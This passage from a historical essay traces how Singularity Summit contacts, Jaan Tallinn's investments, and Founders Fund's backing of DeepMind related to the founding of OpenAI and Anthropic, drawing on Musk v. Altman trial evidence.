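The moderator introduced Tallinn that day as a venture capitalist and a major supporter of the Singularity Institute, but did not mention that he had been on DeepMind's board for ten months. The company said little publicly about itself in those years, and attendees would not have learned from the introduction who was financing AGI.

### Tallinn's stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

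Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind only in the Series B and Series C rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, against about 27 per cent for Founders Fund. Many articles call Tallinn one of DeepMind's first investors, and some put him in the Series A round beside Thiel, but he has corrected this. Despite his fund's small share, Tallinn had a seat on the board, as did Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, so the founders probably valued Tallinn for more than his money. He had helped build a very large technology company from Europe, and he shared Legg's worry about where AGI might lead.

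Tallinn met Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, through MIRI, according to Semafor. Amodei isn't on any Summit programme. He worked at Google and then at OpenAI, where Tallinn regularly met him and others. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research there but never put money into OpenAI. During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company and contacted him immediately.

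Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in its Series A. Tallinn led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tallinn also invested in the Series B, which Anthropic said was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

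The lead investor in a Series A often joins the board. Tallinn told Hsu that he refused a seat because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute when it sold the Summit, to take the seat instead.

Both men had spoken at the 2012 Summit. So had Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic nine years later. He appeared with a group of Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel's foundation pays to work on their own projects instead of going to college. Their appearance on the same programme is limited evidence of the Summit's influence, because each of the three had a more direct connection to Anthropic's beginnings. Tallinn was a major donor to the organisation that Muehlhauser ran, so they had good reason to know each other anyway. Olah and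 Amodei were colleagues at Google and later at OpenAI, and in 2016 they published a paper together on safety problems in machine learning.

### Why does he invest in companies he fears?

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor to address that threat. The following year, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. He told Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to see a company that put safety first, but that he also thought of it as "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

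Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". A company sells a limited number of shares in each round, so any he buys can't go to an investor who is indifferent to the dangers of AI. His investment also gives founders who want to be cautious at least one shareholder who will support them.

He has given another reason for investing in arguments with critics online. He believes that well-known AI founders can raise all the money they want, so the companies would exist whether or not he invested, and that he may as well own some of the shares and spend the proceeds on safety. The shares should also be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will most need his money.

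Critics answered that buying shares signals approval. The programmer Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid sending that signal and partly because a stake might have biased Dai's judgement of the company. Tallinn replied that the signal had given him pause too, and that he had talked to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around that time, but he still could not see that the world would obviously be better if he had refused. When a critic asked whether he could get any money out in time, Tallinn conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if AGI arrives very soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell.

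Tallinn's two reasons don't fit together easily. The insurance argument assumes that his money changes little about the companies, but displacing money from indifferent investors is only worthwhile if a concerned shareholder can change what the companies do. Tallinn had few ways to do that. He owned about 1 per cent of DeepMind and turned down the seat at Anthropic, and he told Hsu that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

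By 2023 he had largely given up on the first reason. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals but wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. The insurance argument still holds, since it depends only on the shares gaining value and his being able to sell them. One public list of grants he funds shows $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving isn't on it.

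### Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, gave a talk titled "The future of life: a cosmic perspective" at the 2011 Summit. In March 2014 he, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risks, especially from AI. The institute's name repeats the first words of his talk's title, so he was evidently already thinking about the subject in 2011.

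Tallinn spoke at the same Summit, but the programme doesn't record whether the two talked. The institute's other three founders are not on any Summit programme and appear to have become involved in different ways. Meia Chita-Tegmark is Tegmark's wife. Anthony Aguirre, a fellow cosmologist, and Tegmark had already founded an organisation that funds physics research. Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student at Harvard, came from the rationalist community in Boston.

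The best evidence of a connection is that Michael Vassar had cultivated a relationship with Tegmark on behalf of the Singularity Institute. Their conversations could have mattered more than Tegmark's thirty-minute talk, though the invitation to speak gave Vassar a good reason to have them.

Tallinn had already co-founded a similar organisation in 2012, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He contributed nearly $200,000. Price said he had heard the arguments about AI many times, but began to take them seriously when he met someone who believed them and had a reputation for being practical in software. Tallinn has described this as lending his "brand" to arguments that people would otherwise ignore. He probably did much the same for Tegmark's institute, which needed credibility with engineers as well as money.

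Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, the year of its conference in Puerto Rico. In 2023 the institute organised a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which Anthropic did not sign. Tallinn told Hsu that the six-month limit was partly meant to make it obvious that no pause was feasible unless governments stepped in. By then Tallinn was a large investor in the AI industry and was helping to run a campaign to slow it down.

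### Vicarious, DeepMind's closest counterpart

At the same 2011 Summit, Dileep George and Scott Brown (later D. Scott Phoenix) gave a joint talk called "From planes to brains: building AI the Wright way". In 2010 they had founded Vicarious, a San Francisco company trying to build AGI from principles found in the brain. George had written his doctoral thesis on how the brain might work and co-founded an earlier brain-inspired company, Numenta, with the inventor Jeff Hawkins.

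Vicarious and DeepMind began in the same year, looked to neuroscience for ideas, sent their main scientific founders or executives to a Summit, and took money from Founders Fund, Thiel's firm. But the fund probably didn't find Vicarious through the Summit, because it knew Phoenix before the company existed. He was entrepreneur-in-residence there before he co-founded Vicarious, according to Intrinsic's *D. Scott Phoenix*. Venture firms give that title to founders who work from their offices while they decide what to start next. Phoenix spoke at the Summit about a year after Vicarious began.

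In an interview with High (2016), *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, Phoenix defined his goal in unusually concrete terms. Given the same sensory experiences that a person has from birth to adulthood, the program should learn the same concepts and have the same abilities. He expected anything the company sold along the way to be "exhaust" from this effort. This was close to Hassabis's view that asking for a product missed the point of AGI. By January 2015, Vicarious had $70 million in backing from investors including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2015).

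Vicarious built a system to read captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. Fifty Years, the venture firm where Phoenix is now a partner, says Vicarious also beat DeepMind at Atari games, including altered versions meant to test whether a program had learned cause and effect. The firm has an interest in praising Phoenix, and it exaggerates when it says that no one was funding AI companies in 2010, since Founders Fund was about to invest in two.

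Vicarious eventually became a robotics business serving factories and warehouses. Phoenix raised about $250 million over a decade, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, called the deal slightly strange because it split the company in two. Phoenix and most of the staff went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics company, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind. Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in 2026 and linked its work with DeepMind's, according to *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI* (Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi, 2026).

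Money from Founders Fund, a brain-inspired plan and a talk at the Summit were not enough to make Vicarious a frontier lab. A shortage of money does not explain why it fared differently from DeepMind, since Vicarious later raised more than a hundred times DeepMind's first investment.

### The AGI companies that stayed small or changed course

In 2018 Tallinn compared the usual pitch of an AGI company to that of a start-up planning to make discoveries in fundamental physics and then use them to gain a commercial advantage. He said this "almost never works", because the company soon has to choose between research and profit. He thought the most capable groups were in universities or in protected parts of rich companies. The careers of other Summit speakers mostly support his view.

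Ben Goertzel kept starting AI projects after his first AI company, Webmind, ran out of money in 2001 following the dot-com crash. By the time he spoke at the 2007 Summit he was running another company, Novamente, and OpenCog followed a year later. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that raised about $36 million by selling cryptocurrency tokens. He also became chief scientist at the robot company of David Hanson, who had spoken at the 2010 Summit on why characters matter for Friendly AI. None of these projects produced an AGI. Goertzel's largest contribution to a frontier lab may have been employing Legg at Webmind, six years before the first Summit.

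Peter Voss spoke at the 2007 Summit about how more intelligence could improve people's lives, and joined a panel with Stephen Omohundro. He had founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to build a general intelligence, and later used its technology to answer telephone calls for businesses. At the same Summit, Barney Pell had recommended funding general research this way, by selling something useful. Voss stayed in business and still aimed to build a general intelligence, but his companies remained small. Omohundro's firm, Self-Aware Systems, became known for his papers on the dangers of AI rather than for any system it built.

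Pell did better commercially. Microsoft bought his search company, Powerset, in the summer of 2008, less than a year after his talk, and used its technology in Bing. The reported price was about $100 million. The sale paid his investors but ended Powerset as an independent route to AGI. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had been an investor since 2006, so Pell, like Phoenix, had its backing before he spoke at a Summit.

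Itamar Arel told the 2009 Summit audience that AGI might be ten years away. He later co-founded Apprente, which built a system to take spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. McDonald's bought the company in September 2019.

Goertzel, Voss, Omohundro, Pell and the founders of Vicarious all ran firms that they hoped would lead to general intelligence, but only Hassabis and Legg's company, DeepMind, became a frontier lab. Anyone who judged the Summit in 2009 by the AGI companies on its stage would have been unimpressed. Founders Fund backed Powerset, Vicarious and DeepMind, but it needed an introduction around a Summit only for DeepMind, whose founders lived in London and had few other ways into Thiel's circle.

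### Steve Jurvetson and Ray Kurzweil

Jurvetson, a partner in the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, spoke at the 2007 Summit on the "dichotomy of designed and evolutionary paths to AI futures". Engineers can plan a system part by part, or they can let it develop through trial and selection, in which case they may not understand the result. His firm later led an early round in Nervana, a company that made hardware and software for deep learning, which Intel bought in 2016. His interest in AI could explain both the talk and the investment, and nothing about the investment suggests that it came through anyone he met at the Summit.

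Kurzweil's move to Google is better documented. He spoke at the last Summit in October 2012 on "How to Create a Mind", also the title of his forthcoming book. Two months later, Google announced it had hired him as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. The announcement came eight days after Singularity University, where he was chancellor, said it had bought the Summit.

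The October talk could not have been the cause, because Kurzweil had already gone to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in July 2012. He brought a draft of the book and hoped for an investment in a company that would develop its ideas. Page persuaded him to do the work inside Google, which had the computers and data that a start-up would lack. The two men were already connected through Singularity University, which Google had supported from its early days.

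Kurzweil might have founded another AGI company that year, but Google took on his plan before the company existed. At Google he led a team that worked on language, including the short replies that Gmail suggests to users. His years at the Summit had kept his ideas in public view, but he was famous before the first one.

### When did each contact begin?

The table sorts the cases by where the important contact came from. "No known link" means there is no evidence that the contact began at a Summit, though some of these people may well have talked there without anyone recording it.

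| Contact | At the Summit | What followed | Where the contact came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Made at or around the Summit** | | | |
| Hassabis and Legg with Thiel | Both founders spoke in 2010 | Founders Fund invested in DeepMind | Yudkowsky's introduction at Thiel's party |
| **Existed before** | | | |
| Tallinn with the Singularity Institute | Spoke in 2011 and 2012 | Large donations; introduction to Amodei | Yudkowsky's essays and the 2009 meeting |
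| Phoenix with Founders Fund | Spoke with George in 2011 | The fund backed Vicarious | His residency at the fund |
| Pell with Founders Fund | Spoke in 2007 | Microsoft bought Powerset | The fund's investment in 2006 |
| Goertzel with Legg | Both spoke in 2010 | Separate AGI projects | Legg's job at Webmind |
| Kurzweil with Google | Spoke every year | Joined Google in December 2012 | Page and Singularity University |
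| **No known link** | | | |
| Tallinn with Hassabis | Spoke in different years | Tallinn invested and joined DeepMind's board | Acquainted since about 2011, place unknown |
| Tallinn with Amodei | Only Tallinn spoke | Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A | MIRI |
| Olah with Amodei | Only Olah spoke, in 2012 | Both co-founded Anthropic | Their work at Google and OpenAI |
| Tegmark with Tallinn | Both spoke in 2011 | Both co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Not established |
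| Voss with later backers | Spoke in 2007 | His companies stayed small | Not established |
| Jurvetson with Nervana | Spoke in 2007 | His firm led an early round | Not established |

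## Does a chain of events lead from DeepMind's funding to OpenAI and Anthropic?

A chain of events leads from Founders Fund's investment in DeepMind to the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Thiel's fund put Hassabis in touch with Elon Musk, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, and Musk paid for a rival lab, OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic. There is good evidence for most of these events, but it is harder to say how much each one depended on the one before, because from 2012 onwards other causes were pushing the same people in the same direction.

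Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. He sued in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charity he had funded, and the case reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. The trial made the founders' old emails public, and several founders testified under oath. According to the news summaries in Feedbagel's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose history of OpenAI was right.

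### 1. Founders Fund brings Hassabis and Musk together

By 2012 Founders Fund had invested in both DeepMind and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis met Musk at a conference the fund organised, then got a tour of SpaceX, where the two had lunch in the cafeteria.

Musk told Hassabis that he wanted people to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow them there. According to *The control key* (2023), an article by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. Although he normally avoided investing in companies he did not run, he promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

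Accounts differ on how much Thiel had to do with the meeting. In the podcast episode *Speedrun* (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025), Thiel claims that his side "sort of brokered" it. Musk also dates the meeting to 2012 in *Complaint* (2024), his first court filing against OpenAI, but doesn't mention Thiel or the conference. Isaacson mentions a conference but doesn't name the organiser. Thiel has an interest in claiming a part in a Silicon Valley legend, but Metz and colleagues had reported the fund's role almost two years before the podcast.

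Accounts of the story also differ. In Thiel's version, Hassabis says his own AI will be able to follow Musk to Mars, which sounds like a boast, while in the others he warns Musk about AI in general. In all of them, Musk took the danger seriously afterwards. Like Tallinn, he responded to his fear of AI by buying shares in a company that was trying to build it.

The link between the 2010 investment and this meeting is strong. Without the conference, Musk might still have met Hassabis through Luke Nosek, who sat on DeepMind's board, had worked with Musk at PayPal, and had pushed Founders Fund to back SpaceX. But Nosek knew Hassabis through the same investment, so that introduction would also have depended on it.

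### 2. Google buys DeepMind

Musk may have helped Google find DeepMind. In Isaacson's account, Musk described the company to his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, a few weeks after the lunch. Metz and colleagues instead write that Page "wanted in" because he saw a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing Atari games that it had learned by itself. Both could be true, since Musk's tip could have led Page to watch the demonstration.

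Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The auction for Geoffrey Hinton's image-recognition team in late 2012 changed his mind. Baidu had first offered Hinton and his two students $12 million, but the bidding ended at $44 million. DeepMind could not compete for researchers at those prices, and Hassabis concluded that he had to sell the company.

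Founders Fund had also refused to lead DeepMind's next funding round at about this time. The fund probably contributed to the sale both by keeping DeepMind alive long enough to be worth buying and by later leaving Hassabis without a main backer.

By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014.

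Reports of the price vary. Metz and colleagues say Google offered $650 million, Fortune (2023) gives $500 million, and The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* gives a range of $400 million to $650 million. Across that range, Founders Fund's 27 per cent stake would have been worth roughly $110 million to $175 million.

Musk tried to stop the sale after hearing of Google's plan at the end of 2013. With Nosek, who was still a director of DeepMind, he tried to raise the money to buy the company himself. According to his complaint, the two made a last effort to persuade Hassabis in an hour-long call, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. The effort failed, and Musk made a profit on his shares but had no further say in the company.

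The purchase is beyond dispute, but the earlier links only partly explain it. They explain why DeepMind existed, and perhaps how Page first heard of it. The sudden demand for AI researchers came from Hinton's results in Toronto, and neither Hinton nor his students had any known tie to the Summit.

### 3. Sam Altman takes up AGI

Sam Altman, the other partner in OpenAI's founding, has a much weaker connection to Thiel's investment. In 2014 he became president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. That February, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind, he wrote on his blog that AGI, if anyone made it, would "be the biggest development in technology ever". He added that several companies were working on it and that the good ones were "very secretive".

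Thiel could well have told Altman about those companies. DeepMind and Vicarious both fitted the description, and Founders Fund had invested in both. Altman and Thiel also worked together. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator and by then "very involved", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But the email doesn't show that they had discussed DeepMind the year before. The timing of the blog post is suggestive, though anyone who read the business news that January could have learned that Google had bought an AI company.

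Altman also had his own reasons. Mills and colleagues report that the idea of a thinking machine had fascinated him since his youth. He then read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. On 25 February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that treating it as a problem for the distant future was "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

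Bostrom had spoken at the first Summit, so the book is a second link between the Summit's circle and OpenAI. But he had published on existential risk before 2006, and people could read the book in 2014 without having heard of the conference. The book also reached Musk, who recommended it publicly in August 2014 and compared the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons.

Critics have suspected that Altman talked about danger partly to win over people who might have opposed an AGI company. He published his warning ten months before OpenAI's launch and three months before he proposed the lab to Musk. He did not make up the warning for the launch, though the dates don't settle whether he was sincere.

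Altman may have wanted a lab even earlier. In *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, Dyos (2025) reports Altman's recollection that in 2014 he was already telling people he wanted "to start an AGI effort", and that some were afraid to talk to him as a result. If he remembers the year correctly, he had the idea before he discussed it with Musk. His recollection also suggests that AGI was not yet a very respectable subject two years after the last Summit.

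### 4. Musk and Altman found OpenAI

In March 2015 Altman asked Musk to help him draft an open letter to the US government about AI. Two months later he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

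Thiel had made much the same argument in 2007 against giving up dangerous technologies. Altman could have reached it on his own, since it is an obvious argument for anyone who believes AGI is both dangerous and inevitable.

The order of events in 2015 matters, because several people and meetings have received credit for the idea.

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | A conference on the future of AI opens in Puerto Rico |
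| 25 February | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity |
| 25 May | Altman proposes a lab to Musk, who answers that it is "probably worth a conversation" |
| 24 June | Altman sends a detailed plan, and Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| July | Musk and Page quarrel at Musk's birthday party, in the New York Times account |
| A few weeks later | Musk has dinner with Altman and several researchers |
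| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board meets for the first time, at SpaceX |
| 8 December | OpenAI incorporates as a nonprofit |
| 11 December | OpenAI announces itself to the public |

#### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk told the jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species over intelligent machines. In Musk's version, reported in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that it would be fine so long as the AI survived. In Isaacson's account, Page argued that if a machine could be conscious, its consciousness would be as valuable as a person's.

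The two men probably did have this argument, but the date is uncertain. Isaacson places it at a birthday party in 2013, and Musk's complaint gives the same year. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified it took place in 2015. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it at a party in July 2015.

If the guests are right, the insult cannot have given Musk the idea for OpenAI, because he had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. It might still have made him more determined before the dinner with Altman a few weeks later. If the insult came in 2013, it would explain why he tried so hard to stop Google from buying DeepMind that winter. Musk says he often raised the dangers of AI with Page, so there may have been more than one argument, and people may remember them as one.

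#### The Puerto Rico conference

Some accounts trace OpenAI to the Puerto Rico conference instead. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn's Future of Life Institute organised it, and Musk gave the institute $10 million that year. Tegmark and Tallinn had both spoken at Summits, so this would also connect the Summit to OpenAI, but without involving DeepMind.

There is little evidence that the conference led to OpenAI. Altman, who proposed the lab, was not in Puerto Rico, and he suggested it to Musk nearly five months after the conference. In his complaint, Musk gives a long account of how OpenAI began. He describes a series of dinners he held after Google bought DeepMind, to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer, but he does not mention the conference. It may well have made Musk more willing to spend money on AI safety, but he was already worried about the problem two years earlier.

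#### What the founders said about their motives

Musk and Altman contradicted each other in court on many points, but they agreed that they had founded OpenAI to stop someone else from controlling AGI. According to Fortune (2026), Altman testified that they did so partly because no single person should control it, however good that person's intentions. CNN's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he also said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead.

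Both men had reasons to tell the story this way. Musk wanted the jury to see a charity with a public purpose, and Altman wanted to explain why the others had resisted Musk's later attempt to take control. The emails are better evidence, since the founders wrote them before they fell out. In November 2015 Musk proposed calling the lab "Freemind", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He wanted a name that suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

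This fear centred on Hassabis. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified that Musk was "fixated" on him, and that the first thing he recalled Musk asking at a dinner with Altman was whether Hassabis was evil. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The following year Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said that for the same reason they could not let Musk have absolute control either.

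There is strong evidence that DeepMind's position inside Google was a main motive for founding OpenAI, at least for Musk. But Altman's first email names only Google, which had also employed Hinton and his students since the auction. Altman could have cited them to make the same case for a rival lab, though Musk probably would not have felt as strongly about it.

#### The people and the money

OpenAI also needed researchers, and they came from elsewhere. Sutskever, its chief scientist, was one of the two students Google had acquired with Hinton, so his route to OpenAI began with the image-recognition results of 2012. Altman recalled pitching him the idea in a hallway at a conference, after which the two agreed to meet for dinner.

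Musk claimed in his complaint that his phone call on launch day convinced Sutskever to join. Brockman gave the court a different account, in which he himself was at the center of the recruiting, according to Local News Matters. The emails from that day fit either account. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Altman soon replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

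That afternoon Musk sent congratulations to eight members of the new team, including Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy. None of the eight appears on a Summit programme. Mills and colleagues describe OpenAI's early recruits as people who already believed in AGI, some because they feared it and others because they expected it to bring utopia. Both attitudes had been common at the Summits, but by 2015 people could have acquired them in many other ways.

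DeepMind tried to keep OpenAI's founding team from forming. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore other offers. DeepMind had already offered Schulman $250,000 a year.

Musk gave most of OpenAI's early money. He says he gave more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, while Roytburg puts his donations at $38 million or more. OpenAI also named Thiel as a donor at its launch, so he had a direct connection to the lab as well as the indirect one through DeepMind. But he was one of several donors, and nothing suggests that the project depended on him.

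OpenAI's founders began discussing an idea from the Summits almost at once. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that OpenAI's policy of publishing its work was "actually very dangerous", and recommended a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the rationalist community. In Sutskever's summary for his colleagues, the post argued that if an intelligence explosion happens suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a great many computers to build an unsafe one first. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI, and Musk replied "Yup". Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon had argued for both premises at the Summit, but here the founders got them from a blog post that a rival had recommended.

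### 5. OpenAI staff leave to found Anthropic

Fear of DeepMind also helped to split Musk from OpenAI. In January 2018 he wrote that the lab was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to Metz and colleagues, he had already tried to take control of it and make it a commercial operation allied with his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused. Musk announced his departure in February, and OpenAI suddenly needed another source of money.

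Altman ran into Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a conference in Sun Valley, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in a for-profit company that Altman and OpenAI had set up under the nonprofit. Dario Amodei, who led the work on the language model GPT-3, thought the deal was making the lab too commercial. Five people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. When this failed, they left, and in 2021 they started Anthropic.

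Reports differ on the size of the group. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) mentions seven former leaders of OpenAI, AI Business counts eleven employees, and Metz and colleagues report about 15 engineers and scientists. The smallest number probably covers only the co-founders.

This link is strong in one sense, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over Microsoft's money and Altman's leadership. But that quarrel had little to do with Thiel's investment ten years earlier. Amodei also had other influences, including his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and whose members had come to care a great deal about AI risk. Metz and colleagues write that the plan for Anthropic was to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built, under very tight controls. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large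 funding round, had met Amodei through MIRI, so Anthropic is more closely connected to the Summit's hosts by that route than through DeepMind.

Dissatisfied founders continued to start new labs. Musk now has his own AI company, xAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

### Did the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic attend a Summit?

There is no evidence that Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, Dario Amodei or his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, ever attended a Summit. None of them appears on a programme, but the programmes list only speakers, so any of them could have been in the audience. Altman was running a start-up nearby when the 2010 Summit took place in San Francisco.

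The known routes of OpenAI's founders into AGI do not require them to have attended a Singularity Summit. Musk credits Hassabis with alarming him about AI. Altman had an early interest in the subject and was influenced by Bostrom's book, and Sutskever came from Hinton's laboratory. Brockman worked at the payments company Stripe until 2015 and joined OpenAI after Altman approached him that year.

Chris Olah, who appeared with the Thiel Fellows in 2012, is the only Anthropic founder with a clear connection to the Summit. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, is a less direct connection. He announced in 2010 that he would go to that year's Summit, and he later married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. He was also involved with OpenAI before the split. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, reported that Karnofsky was annoyed by OpenAI's proposed move to a for-profit company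 and might give it more money if it remained a nonprofit.

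## Would the labs have been founded without the Summit?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had few known ties to the Summit, so the case that it produced AI labs rests mainly on DeepMind. People who make that case may mean any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the Summit gave DeepMind's founders the idea of building AGI, introduced them to an investor, brought them money they could not have raised elsewhere, or made them worry about its dangers.

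| Claim about the Summit | What would support it | DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| It supplied the idea of AGI | The founders had no such plan before they encountered the Summit | Legg had a forecast of AGI by about 2001, and Hassabis wanted to build AI from his teens |
| It supplied the introduction | The founders met their investor through it and had no other easy way to reach him | Yudkowsky introduced them at a party around the event, but Legg had known him for ten years |
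| It supplied the money | The investor they met there paid, and nobody else would have | Founders Fund paid, and most other investors refused |
| It supplied the worry about risk | The founders began to worry, or to act on their worry, after a Summit | Legg was worried years earlier |

The first claim fails for Legg. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he formed his views on AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would become more valuable, so people would look harder for them and probably find them. He worked out that some time in the 2020s it should be possible to train a program on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected that to lead to AGI. In 2011 he gave 2025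 as the most likely year for AGI and 2028 as the average of his forecast. Kurzweil did influence DeepMind, but through a book that Legg read about five years before the first Summit.

Legg also said he had worried about the safety of AGI since well before DeepMind, which fits his arguments with Yudkowsky in 2008. Acting on that worry was harder, as DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time. The researcher feared for his career, although he had already published on the subject.

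Hassabis's worries are harder to date. According to Mallaby's biography, as quoted in *Book review*, he thought AI would be safest if a single group built it, and imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a gifted boy trained to fight aliens. Hassabis could have learned about both without the Summit. The best evidence that his worries were sincere is that DeepMind turned down Facebook's higher offer over safety conditions. But he also thought Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, which gave him another reason to refuse.

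That leaves the introduction and the money.

### Could DeepMind have raised the money elsewhere?

Hassabis recalled that "finding initial funding for this was very hard", according to Tremendous, a blog by an angel investor. The blogger gives four reasons for refusing to fund DeepMind in 2010: it had no product, no revenue, no way to earn any, and a founder with no experience. The last is wrong, because Hassabis had run a games studio for years, though its failure may have put investors off just as much. The blogger, who looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year, says he would have refused too. Neuron Makers, a site on the history of AI, calls the company "close to unfundable" by the usual logic of venture capital.

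Skeptical investors who asked scientists for advice would have heard no reason to change their minds. In *DeepMind* (2022), a collection of quotations from the company's own podcast, Legg recalls that ten or twelve years earlier the notion of AGI was "lunatic fringe". He says people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, and that some of them later applied to DeepMind for jobs. Being in London made it even harder to attract investors. *Book review* reports that even Thiel compared investing in AI in Britain to investing in Cambodia.

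So the founders needed an unusual investor, but Thiel was not the only one. The financier David Gammon joined the board on the same day as Luke Nosek of Founders Fund. Tallinn's fund and Musk invested later, and Neuron Makers also lists the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing as an investor. These names are limited evidence that someone else would have invested first, because a person who buys shares in a company that already has staff and a famous backer takes much less risk than the first investor, and may be following that investor's judgement. Tallinn is the most plausible substitute, because he already took AGI seriously and knew Yudkowsky. But it is unclear whether he would have invested £1.4 million in 2010, since his first gift to the Singularity Institute, in 2009, was $5,000.

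The founders could also have waited. If Hassabis and Legg had still been at University College London when companies bid for Geoffrey Hinton's team in late 2012, raising money or getting well-paid jobs would have been far easier. So a failed search for funding in 2010 would probably have delayed them by about two years rather than stopped them for good.

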